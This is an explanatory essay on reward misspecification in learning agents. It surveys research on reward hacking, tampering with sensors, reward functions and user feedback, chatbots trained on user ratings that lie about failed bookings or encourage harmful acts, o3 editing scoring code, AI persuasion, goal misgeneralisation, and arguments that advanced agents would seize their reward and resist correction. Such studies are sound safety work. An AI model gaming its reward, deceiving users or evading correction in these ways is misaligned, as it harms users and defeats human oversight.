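When the list of policies is finite, a useful proxy that differs from the true reward always exists, under a mild condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because raising its reward takes at least one more clean room, and a dirty kitchen can at most cancel out that room's value. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it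 ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. In this example, a designer can safely leave out details if together they matter less than any single detail that stays in.

The theorem counts a proxy as hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even by a tiny amount and even if training would never lead from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues call this definition "arguably too strict", and the theorem does not prove that optimising a proxy must end badly, though it is sometimes read that way. They recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before release. That is sensible for a chatbot whose weights stay fixed, but an agent that never stops learning would need repeated checks.

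### Leaving out something the user values

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies rewards that are accurate but incomplete, as in the forced-exercise case. In its model, a person values several things, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the robot's objective includes only some of them.

Suppose a user has 30 free hours a week and values both exercise and time with friends. The benefit of each is the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hours matter most. The assistant's reward counts only exercise.

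| Exercise (hours) | Friends (hours) | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 15 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 0 | 5.5 |

The assistant does good at first, then harm, and finally leaves the user worse off than before it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if optimisation converges, everything the objective omits ends up at its lowest possible level. Time with friends can't fall below zero, but under fairly general conditions the user's loss has no limit if the objective omits something that can keep getting worse, such as debt.

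The same paper gives some of the best theoretical support for Silver and Sutton's outer level. If the user can replace the objective at regular intervals, and always names the things they currently care about most, each round makes them better off. In the example, the user would switch the objective to friends once exercise took up more than half of their free time. The guarantee holds only if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with how fast the user reacts, and doesn't interfere with the switching. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to turn it off immediately.

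The person in this model also sees the true state of the world and knows what matters most to them. So the result applies to an assistant that crowds out the user's friends, because the user can feel that loss, but not to one that fakes the readings the user relies on.

Adding a reward for a means to an end can also go wrong. Such a reward helped Singh's hungry creature learn to open boxes, but *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) includes a theorem about how badly this can turn out. Suppose finishing a project is worth 1,000 but takes 10,000 steps, so the agent averages 0.1 per step. If a proxy also gives 50 for every step the agent spends holding the necessary tools, the agent maximizes its proxy reward by holding them forever.

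### How experts get rewards wrong

The theory so far assumes that somebody can choose a sensible objective. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined how experts do this in practice by reviewing 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. All eight research teams that explained how they designed their reward had used trial and error. At least 13 papers rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, not only its results. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

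In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning design a reward function for a small version of Singh's creature, which has to drink before it can eat. Although the participants knew exactly what the creature should achieve, 53 percent submitted a reward function that failed in at least one arrangement of food and water. 83 percent of the reward functions worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, compared with 47 percent when they were in opposite corners.

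One participant gave the creature 1 point per step for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Under these reasonable-looking rewards, the creature scored highest by standing at the water and drinking forever. This earned it 0.3 at every step, whereas a trip to the food risked several steps at −1 on the way. In all, 83 percent of participants had scored how good each situation was in itself, and fewer than a third mentioned how rewards add up over time. An agent that treats users' praise as reward can also keep collecting it without doing what they want, like the virtual dog that stepped back and forth forever.

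The experts also tended to fit the reward to the learner they were using. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions with different discount factors and learning rates. A reward function's performance with one setting barely predicted its performance with another. One was among the better ones when the discount factor γ was 0.8 and among the worst when it was 0.99. This complicates a two-level scheme, because the agent keeps changing while the outer level tunes its reward.

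Designers can test a reward function before training an agent on it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. The score relies on the preferences the person states, so it can be misleading if those don't reflect what the person wants.

### Too much optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurements of how a chatbot's true quality changes as it is trained to score higher on a flawed reward model. Because human ratings would have cost too much, the researchers used a large reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of pairs of answers. They then trained chatbots to score well on the smaller models and checked the results against the large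 one.

The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed this curve:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

d measures how far training has moved the chatbot's answers from those of the original model. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α controls the early gains, and β controls how soon they turn into losses. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the score peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7, and the gain is gone by the time d reaches 7.4.

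Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the losses, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Someone who compared one pair of plans a day would need five and a half years to make 2,000 comparisons. A reward with three weights would need far fewer, but Silver and Sutton propose a neural network.

More reassuringly, a chatbot with six billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger chatbot was no quicker to exploit the reward model's mistakes. This is weak evidence about capable agents, because the chatbots only wrote single answers and could not interfere with a sensor.

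*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. A designer would still need such a law to work out how much feedback a user has to give before the agent can safely optimise harder.

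### Gaming by language models

Language models trained by reinforcement learning now do this outside specially built experiments. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30 percent of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks where it could see how the scoring worked. In a broader set of software tasks, it cheated in fewer than 1 percent of attempts. Cheating included changing the scoring code and finding the stored answer used to check the model's work. The large difference suggests that a single cheating rate for a model means little unless we know what the model could see and change.

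Developers can reduce these rates. When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in May 2025, it said they were 65 percent less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts and loopholes on tasks prone to them.

A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that developers may be unable to build extremely capable agents until they solve specification gaming, in which case they would have the solution by the time such agents exist. Byrnes partly agrees. He expects companies to train away flagrant lying and cheating, because they can detect it about as easily as a wrong answer in mathematics. But he thinks this testing and fixing will work only until an agent can foresee the fixes and plan around them.

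The commenter's argument is convincing for gaming that spoils the product. Nobody will pay for a programming agent that fakes its tests, so its developer has to fix the problem or lose customers. But a fitness assistant that made its users slightly fitter and much lonelier might sell very well. Commercial pressure also corrects only the problems that customers and developers can see. In *Reward function design: a starter pack*, Byrnes adds that a penalty for cheating in practice punishes getting caught, so training can favour cheating that nobody detects.

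### Staying close to trusted behaviour

Designers could accept that the reward is flawed and limit how far the agent departs from behaviour they already trust. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) turn this idea into a guarantee in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a trusted policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require only that the proxy and the true reward be positively correlated under that policy. They define reward hacking as training on the proxy that lowers the true reward below its level under the trusted policy.

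This test is more practical than the one Skalse and colleagues use, because small mistakes don't matter, only whether people would have been better off without the training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a proxy corrected with feedback is not hackable by this test.

In one of Laidlaw's simulations, a few self-driving cars help to control traffic on a motorway. When people drive normally, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times. But cars trained only to maximise average speed learned to block the slip road, which kept motorway traffic moving fast and left everyone behind them waiting indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the link between speed and journey times in normal traffic did not reveal this problem.

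Laidlaw and colleagues proved a minimum for how much the true reward must improve:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are in standard deviations of the rewards under the trusted policy, and r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under that policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the agent's behavior differs from the trusted policy's, counting both the situations it gets into and what it does in them. If r is 0.8 and the proxy gain and χ² are both 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the minimum is −0.25, so the user might be worse off.

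The practical method is to subtract a χ² penalty from the reward during training. The results below are true rewards from three simulations, where closer to zero is better.

| Simulation | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with the best penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
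| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy alone was disastrous in all three tasks. With the best penalty, every agent did better than the trusted policy. The traffic and insulin agents got about 85 percent of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved, but the pandemic agent got only 21 percent. These figures somewhat overstate what designers could expect, because the researchers picked the type and strength of penalty that gave the highest true reward, which designers normally can't measure.

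RLHF already uses a similar penalty, but it compares only individual actions, not the situations they lead to. Gao and colleagues found that in their set-up this penalty worked like stopping training early and gave no better trade-off. In the insulin simulation, where the proxy put too much weight on saving money, agents trained with penalties on actions did no better than the trusted policy. An agent could give slightly less insulin each time, with each dose looking almost normal, until the patient's glucose was far outside the healthy range. An assistant that runs for years could drift in the same way, so its designers would need to compare the situations it reaches as well as its individual actions.

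The penalty would stop the fitness assistant from putting a client's tracker on a paint shaker, because no trusted coach ever does this and the penalty would therefore be infinite. It would also be infinite for any good idea that the coach has never had. With r at 0.8, the penalty is 0.6 standard deviations for always using a plan that the trusted policy picks half the time, and about 6 for always using one that it picks one time in a hundred. A strategy like AlphaGo's move 37, the sort that Silver and Sutton want agents to find, would need an enormous advantage on the proxy to outweigh the penalty.

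The method also needs a trusted policy to start from. A company could train one on records of good human coaches, but Silver's planned superlearner is meant to use no human data. The company could instead trust an earlier version of the agent once people had observed it for long enough, then move forward in small steps. At each step, people would have to check that the reward still matched what the user wanted, which would take much more human feedback than the small amount Silver and Sutton hope for.

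## When the agent can change the feedback it is given

Most repairs to a faulty reward depend on someone noticing and reporting the fault. But feedback can be influenceable, meaning that the agent's actions can change it. A health assistant that talks to its user every day could ask for a rating on the morning after a rest day, keep quiet about a mistake, or convince the user that exhaustion is a sign of progress.

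### Learning a reward while acting on it

In the simplest form of RLHF, engineers freeze the reward model before the chatbot trains against it. The chatbot may exploit the model's mistakes, but it can't change the comparisons people have already made. In the two-level scheme, the agent keeps acting while people give feedback. Its actions this month affect the user's feedback next month, so it can also earn reward by changing that feedback.

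*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal that parent names. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the banker goal will earn the child 10 points and the doctor goal only 1. If the child already knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who wants the most points will ask the mother, choosing the goal while appearing to learn it.

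Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. A process is unriggable if this average is the same for every policy π:

E[R | π]

R is the reward function the agent ends up with, and the average covers everything that might happen while it follows π. A stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, which means the right reward function depends only on facts the agent can discover but can't change. If the two parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled, so the process is uninfluenceable.

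A process can also be unriggable but influenceable. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the flip, the agent can arrange to want the other side to win instead. Its goal still has a 50 percent chance of being a white win and a 50 percent chance of being a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the change, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

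Agents will even sacrifice reward to rig a process. If the child loses 1 point for asking the mother under either goal, the child still asks her, because 9 points are better than 1. Yet the child would have scored higher under both goals by asking the father and then behaving in the same way.

The researchers also trained agents on a small grid with money one step north, a stethoscope one step south and a parent on either side. An agent lost 0.1 points for each step. The mother's answer counted as the correct goal, and an agent that asked nobody was scored on the average of the two goals.

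| What the parents would say | What the agent learned to do | Its own score | Score under the correct goal | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer random | Ask the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the agent avoids a question because the answer would lower its score. A health assistant would do the same if it stopped asking for ratings whenever its user looked tired.

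Armstrong and colleagues write that a process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". The purpose of Silver and Sutton's outer level is to let users modify the process while it runs.

The paper's remedy is to base the reward on what would have happened without the agent's influence. Suppose someone will write down the agent's reward function in an hour and put it in an envelope. If the agent is told to maximise whatever the envelope contains, it can write its own note and put that in instead. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told to maximise what the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, because its own note is no evidence of that. On the grid, agents built this way learned to get the best possible scores.

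### Tampering with the reward, its inputs and its feedback

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use causal influence diagrams to find the points where an agent could interfere. These diagrams have an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. An agent can earn more reward by changing something, and so have an incentive to interfere with it, only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to a reward. Such a path doesn't guarantee that the incentive exists.

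| What the assistant does | Path from action to reward |
|---|---|
| Improves the user's health, as intended | action → health → sensor reading → reward |
| Rewrites the reward network | action → reward function → reward |
| Talks the user out of complaining | action → feedback → reward function → reward |
| Puts the tracker on a paint shaker | action → sensor → sensor reading → reward |

Everitt and colleagues count interfering with feedback as tampering with the reward function, since the feedback trains that function. Forcing someone to exercise is not tampering, because it raises the reward by the intended path.

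One remedy for tampering with the reward function is to have the agent score its plans with its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing by rewriting the function, because scores from the rewritten version don't count. But it may still try to keep the user from correcting the function. In one example, the user wants diamonds, but a faulty reward function gives more reward for rocks. The user will correct the fault if the agent comes near, so an agent that foresees the correction stays away and collects rocks. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by having the agent plan as if its current reward function will guide all its future actions. Such an agent has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects the function and the agent collects diamonds.

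This doesn't help if the reward function takes the user's words as an input, as Silver and Sutton's reward network does. An assistant rewarded for every thank-you has a reason to extract thank-yous even under today's reward function.

Another remedy is to treat feedback as evidence about a fixed reward function that the user has in mind. Praise the agent coaxes out of the user then has no value, provided the agent recognises that it did so. The agent gains only by making the feedback more informative, though it might do this by interrogating the user. Designers must supply a model of how people produce feedback, because the agent never observes the true reward. If the model leaves out pressure, the agent will take pressured praise as sincere, and if the model underestimates the user's reliability, the agent may ignore a valid complaint.

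The envelope method avoids the need for such a model. The agent predicts what feedback the user would have given if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as only displaying the user's heart rate. But Everitt and colleagues note that the agent may then ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the harmless policy. This is a serious drawback for the two-level scheme, because the outer level is supposed to learn from such corrections. For example, the user complained about the late runs because the assistant had recommended them.

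To deal with faked readings, the reward function could use the whole record of the agent's observations and actions, including when it took the tracker. In principle, some such function always works if a reliable way to do the task exists, but the one in the proof rewards only a single known way of doing it, which makes learning pointless. A more practical option is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An assistant that has put the tracker on a paint shaker needs an accurate world model to plan well, and in that model the user is still on the sofa. The reward function would have to interpret those beliefs correctly, and Everitt and colleagues leave to future experiments the question of whether designers can train one that does.

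### A reward model retrained on the agent's own behaviour

An agent can distort its reward even when it can't influence what people say, because its behaviour determines what they get to judge. Many companies now repeat RLHF in rounds. The chatbot writes new answers, raters compare them, and engineers retrain the reward model on the results. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this loop as a two-level problem in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds:

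dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + ∂J/∂φ × dφ/dθ

θ stands for the policy's parameters and φ for the reward model's. J is the average reward of the policy's answers, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot, and F is J once the reward model has been retrained on those answers. The first term is the ordinary training signal, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second is the steering term, which measures how a change in the policy would change the retrained reward model and therefore the policy's future reward.

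Standard training drops the steering term. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this leads to "alignment collapse", in which the policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates. By the time retraining has corrected one mistake, the policy has moved to another region where the reward model has little data.

It may seem odd to fix this by making the policy take account of its influence, when the trouble in the parent example came from an agent that did so. The difference is that here the raters are honest. An overrated answer will lose its high score once raters have judged it, so a policy that looks ahead has less reason to produce it. In a simplified form, the correction is:

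corrected reward = r − k(r − U)

Here r is the reward model's score, U is the answer's true value, and k depends on how much training on the answer would change its score. Suppose k is 0.5. An answer with a score of 8 and a true value of 4 gets a corrected reward of 6, while one with a score of 6 and a true value of 7 gets 6.5, so the policy now favours the better answer.

Since designers don't know U, the researchers also tested a version that estimates the error from the reward model's last update. If retraining has just lowered an answer's score, the score was probably too high.

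They first tried the method on a small simulated task with a known best action. Under standard training, the policy approached the best action and then drifted away, while the corrected policy reached it. Either of two simpler changes also largely eliminated this collapse in standard training: using a reward model with 256 units in each layer instead of 32, or training on all past data instead of the 50 most recent samples. Keeping 500 samples did not reliably prevent the collapse. An agent that stores no past data, like the one Oak Lab plans, couldn't use the second change.

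In the language-model test, a chatbot with one billion parameters trained for 500 rounds, with another copy of the same model as the rater. A larger model then compared the chatbots' answers to 817 questions that often lead models to repeat falsehoods. Against standard training, the version that used the rater's true preferences won 440 comparisons and lost 256, a win rate of 63.2 percent excluding ties. The version that estimated the error won 242 and lost 201, or 54.6 percent, with 374 ties. Only the second version could be used with real users, and its lead is small given that each version was trained only once.

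In all these tests, the policy could choose which answers the rater saw but couldn't sway the rater. The exact steering term favours any answer that would push the retrained reward model towards scoring the policy higher. This discourages exploitation when the ratings are honest, but it would encourage persuasion if the agent could sway the user who gives them.

### When the user's preferences change

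An agent may also change what the user wants, so that the user's later praise is sincere. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by letting the user's reward function change over time, partly in response to the agent's actions.

In the paper's main example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them and would give the first one −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and from then on he gives each one +100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. An agent that adds up Bob's reactions and plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him.

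Most people would say that the agent has wronged Bob. But the user who hated running for four weeks and then enjoyed it for eight produces the same pattern of ratings, and many people would say the agent coached that user well. Carroll and colleagues point out that two cases can be mathematically identical and still deserve opposite verdicts. A designer therefore has to decide whose judgement counts, and the researchers compare eight ways to do so.

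| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment, as they are then | Rewards the agent for converting Bob |
| The person at the end, looking back | Ignores every objection Bob had before he changed |
| The person at the start | Blocks later changes of mind |
| The person as they would have become without the agent | Gives up on improvements that only the agent could bring about |
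| The person at each moment, if the agent leaves their development unchanged | Often allows the agent to do nothing else but stand by |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the agent less capable |
| One version of the person that the designer picks | Requires someone to decide which version is right |
| Every version of the person, all of whom must prefer the agent to no agent | Often allows only inaction |

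Trusting the person's initial preferences can go wrong in two ways, even though it sounds like the safest choice. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the agent learns his preferences, the agent will keep him a believer and will convert him back if he starts to doubt. Retraining the reward may not help, because Bob will still be a believer and will ask for the same thing. The second case is Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An agent that follows his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there, even though he would later rate it at −10 per step.

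Silver and Sutton's footnote, which makes the user's feedback the agent's overall objective, is closest to the first row. In their main text, the user can keep adjusting the reward, so the user's current judgment also decides the outcome, even if the user has changed.

Changing how far ahead the agent plans doesn't solve the problem either. A long horizon lets the agent use slow kinds of influence and benefit from them. A short horizon rules these out, but it also makes the agent ignore delayed harm, such as the trust a site loses through clickbait. Experience-driven agents are supposed to pursue goals over months or years, so slow influence would be the bigger problem for them.

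Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. People help friends whose wishes change even though they have no theory of which wishes count, and an agent might learn to make similarly acceptable compromises. This hope seems fair for an agent with a good grasp of human norms, but it is harder to see how a reward network trained only on satisfaction ratings would acquire that grasp.

### Training on simulated users

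OpenAI's flattering ChatGPT update mixed user ratings with several other changes. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of such feedback by training a chatbot only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. The chatbot was Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, which had already been safety-trained. Other language models simulated the users, because exposing real people to the results would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

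In one setting, users asked a chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. They tended to react badly if the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved when it supported them, so it learned to encourage them. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

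The therapy result is unsurprising if every user rewards bad advice, so the researchers made most users reward good advice. Even when only 2 percent of users approved of harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It gave them that encouragement and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

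The researchers then tried to prevent the behaviour. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75 percent of the training data, made little difference to the harm but improved scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying but steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect. When the chatbot wrote out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

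The users were simulated, and some of their reactions were unrealistic, as the researchers admit. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm. The experiments therefore show that an agent can learn to find and exploit a weakness in the feedback, but not how common such weaknesses are among real people.

Paid raters are usually anonymous, so a chatbot trained on their ratings can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A personal agent that has worked with one user for a year, by contrast, would have learned what makes that person say yes. Williams and colleagues expect that training a separate model for each user would make the effects worse.

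### Feedback after the consequences

Silver and Sutton would object that these users gave their feedback before seeing the consequences. Someone who thanks a chatbot for a booking will feel differently on learning at the airport that it doesn't exist. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether delaying feedback helps by training chatbots on feedback given either right after a conversation or after a simulation of its consequences.

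In the main setting, a chatbot advises a shopper on three products. The chatbot can see all the products' features, but the shopper has to ask about them. The shopper's true benefit is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that lacks a required feature. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $500 when the cheapest suitable product costs $400 gets 0.8. Language models played the shoppers and rated the service.

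With immediate feedback, satisfaction kept rising during training while true benefit fell below zero. One shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot falsely said that two of the three televisions had it. When feedback came after the simulated purchase, satisfaction and true benefit both rose, and the chatbot told the same shopper that none of the televisions was suitable. Chatbots trained on restaurant and course recommendations showed the same pattern. Training on delayed feedback in the shopping task also made the chatbot more truthful on general tests, and a study with human participants found gains in both benefit and satisfaction.

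Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rating depends on. An immediate rating reflects what the shopper expects, and the chatbot can raise expectations by lying. The simulated purchase leaves out what the chatbot said about the product, so lying can't improve the outcome the shopper sees, even if the simulation is sometimes wrong.

This is the most direct evidence for Silver and Sutton's preference for consequences over prejudgement, and it is strong for the kind of deception it covers. The shopper could find out whether the television had the required feature, and the chatbot could not discuss this with them before the rating. A health assistant would still be talking to the user when the consequences arrived, and could blame the user's exhaustion on work. Delayed feedback would catch the chatbot that lied about a booking, but probably not the one that talked its user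 out of travelling, because that user never learns what the trip would have been like. It also would not protect Bob, who is entirely satisfied once he has changed.

### How persuasive AI is

The danger of letting an agent influence the feedback it gets depends partly on how well it can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which typically took about 14 minutes.

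Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although they had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses. After further coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. In a separate test with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children.

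Much of the AI's advantage came from the amount of information it gave. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, whereas the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. A designer could limit a personal assistant in a similar way, but it would still be as persuasive as a champion debater.

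*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive of the seven tested.

Most of these experiments measured political opinions, and ratings of a training plan may behave differently. They could be harder to shift, because the user has direct evidence such as sore legs, or easier, because a user can change a 6 to a 7 without changing a conviction. Hackenburg and colleagues prompted their models to persuade by giving information. An assistant in the two-level scheme would instead get a reward each time an attempt at persuasion worked, so it could learn what persuades its own user.

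## What the trained agent would pursue

An agent that could raise its reward by persuading its user won't necessarily try to do so. Reward shapes an agent during training, but the agent may end up pursuing something that was only correlated with reward. An agent's goal here means whatever its choices steer towards across many situations, including ones it didn't encounter in training.

The health assistant could end up pursuing a high output from the reward network by any means. It could instead pursue the user's health, as the designer intended, or something else that correlates with reward, such as having the user out walking. These goals produce the same behaviour in ordinary training, because a walk both raises the reward and improves the user's health, but they lead to different behaviour later.

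| What the assistant pursues | It finds a way to edit the readings | The user swaps walking for swimming |
|---|---|---|
| Reward itself | Edits them | Objects if swimming scores lower |
| The user's health | Leaves them alone | Encourages the swimming |
| The user out walking | Leaves them alone | Nags the user to walk again |

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the last kind of failure in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through computer-generated levels. The agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which in training was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged monsters and cleared gaps, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This failure, in which an agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, is called goal misgeneralisation.

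Placing the coin at random in a few percent of the training levels made the mistake much rarer. This fix is easy when designers know which two things to separate. But a health assistant's reward correlates with hundreds of things, and nobody would think to separate them all.

### Why a planner can reject a rewarding plan

The CoinRun agent did not plan explicitly. An agent with a world model does, but it has to evaluate each plan with its value function because it receives the reward only after acting.

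In the fitness example, plan B earned a reward of 0.68 and faking all three readings earned 1.00. Suppose the assistant has never faked a reading. It learned its value function over months in which good scores followed walks and early nights. That function gives the faking plan a value of 0.1, because plans that annoyed the user have tended to end badly. The assistant therefore picks plan B, although faking would earn a much higher reward.

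Suppose the assistant fakes the readings once by accident. If we treat each plan as a single step and use a step size α of 0.5, the estimated value of faking rises from 0.1 to 0.55. A second accident raises it to 0.775, and from then on the assistant prefers faking.

Steven Byrnes uses addictive drugs to make the same point in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Many people refuse to try a drug because they know they would enjoy it and want more. The brain's reward would be high, but they decide based on the value they place on the plan beforehand, which is low. Some people go further and alter the reward. An alcoholic, for example, may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. We admire this in a person, but a designer would be less pleased with an agent that did it, because an agent that protects its present values from the reward function also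 protects them from the designer.

Byrnes thinks goal misgeneralisation mostly corrects itself in an agent that never stops learning. If the coin were moved, a CoinRun agent that kept learning would get no reward at the end of the level and would lower its estimate of the value of going there. He makes two exceptions. The correction comes too late if the agent takes a step nobody can undo, such as copying itself to another computer or rewriting its reward function. It never comes if the agent deliberately avoids the situation it would learn from, as people do with addictive drugs. Continued learning therefore helps much less with the most serious mistakes than with everyday ones.

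### The case that advanced agents would seize their reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a capable enough agent would try to take control of its reward. In its thought experiment, a box displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent can explain its past rewards as matching either the number on the box or the number the camera saw. Since the two numbers have always been the same, the data can't separate these explanations.

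The agent can test which explanation is right by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward goes up, which supports the camera explanation over the other. More generally, an agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people, and, as Cohen and colleagues write, "no observation can refute that".

The argument rests on six assumptions.

| Assumption | In the case of the health assistant | Main doubt |
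|---|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its world at least as well as people do | It considers that its reward might come from the stored readings | An agent without human data has to think of this unaided |
| It plans rationally and knows when learning more is worth the cost | It runs a test if the answer could be worth a lot | This takes for granted that its plans aim at reward |
| It has no strong built-in bias towards the intended explanation | "Health" and "readings" seem about equally plausible | Designers might find a way to build such a bias in |
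| Testing the two explanations is cheap | Altering one night's sleep score costs almost nothing | Close monitoring raises the price |
| With enough possible actions, some way to control the reward probably exists | It can write code, send messages and pay people | It fails for an agent with few actions, such as a chess program |
| An advanced agent will beat weaker opponents in a game it can win | The user and the company try to stop it and can't | People can prepare first, with help from other AI systems |

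An agent that had seized its reward could still use more resources to add safeguards, each making it slightly less likely that anyone would take the reward away. This is why Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Decoder that deploying such an agent would probably be "incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

Most of the assumptions are reasonable for a very capable agent with access to the internet, but the second is doubtful. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against it in 2022, saying that trained agents do not in general try to obtain reward. In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. For example, a robot might get a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Its network is processing rubbish and bins at those moments, so training strengthens rubbish-clearing. If the robot later learns that pressing a button delivers the reward, it will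 judge that plan by the aims it already has. It will reject the plan because pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish.

Proponents of the reward-control argument can answer that training selects for high reward and so should select for agents that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for leaving descendants and produced people who want food, friends and children. Selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with reward. The theorems showing that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest reward typically assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, and a real agent that did that would soon wreck itself.

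The two sides are partly describing different kinds of agent. Turner's claim was about methods that adjust a policy directly, with no planning. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that predicts its future reward and picks the plan with the highest prediction, so it pursues reward by construction. Silver and Sutton's agent could be either. The argument of Cohen and colleagues applies fairly directly if the agent's world model predicts the reward signal itself and the agent plans far ahead with those predictions, while Turner's applies if it relies on a value function built from past experience. The two kinds can also overlap, because a network trained without any planner can learn to plan internally.

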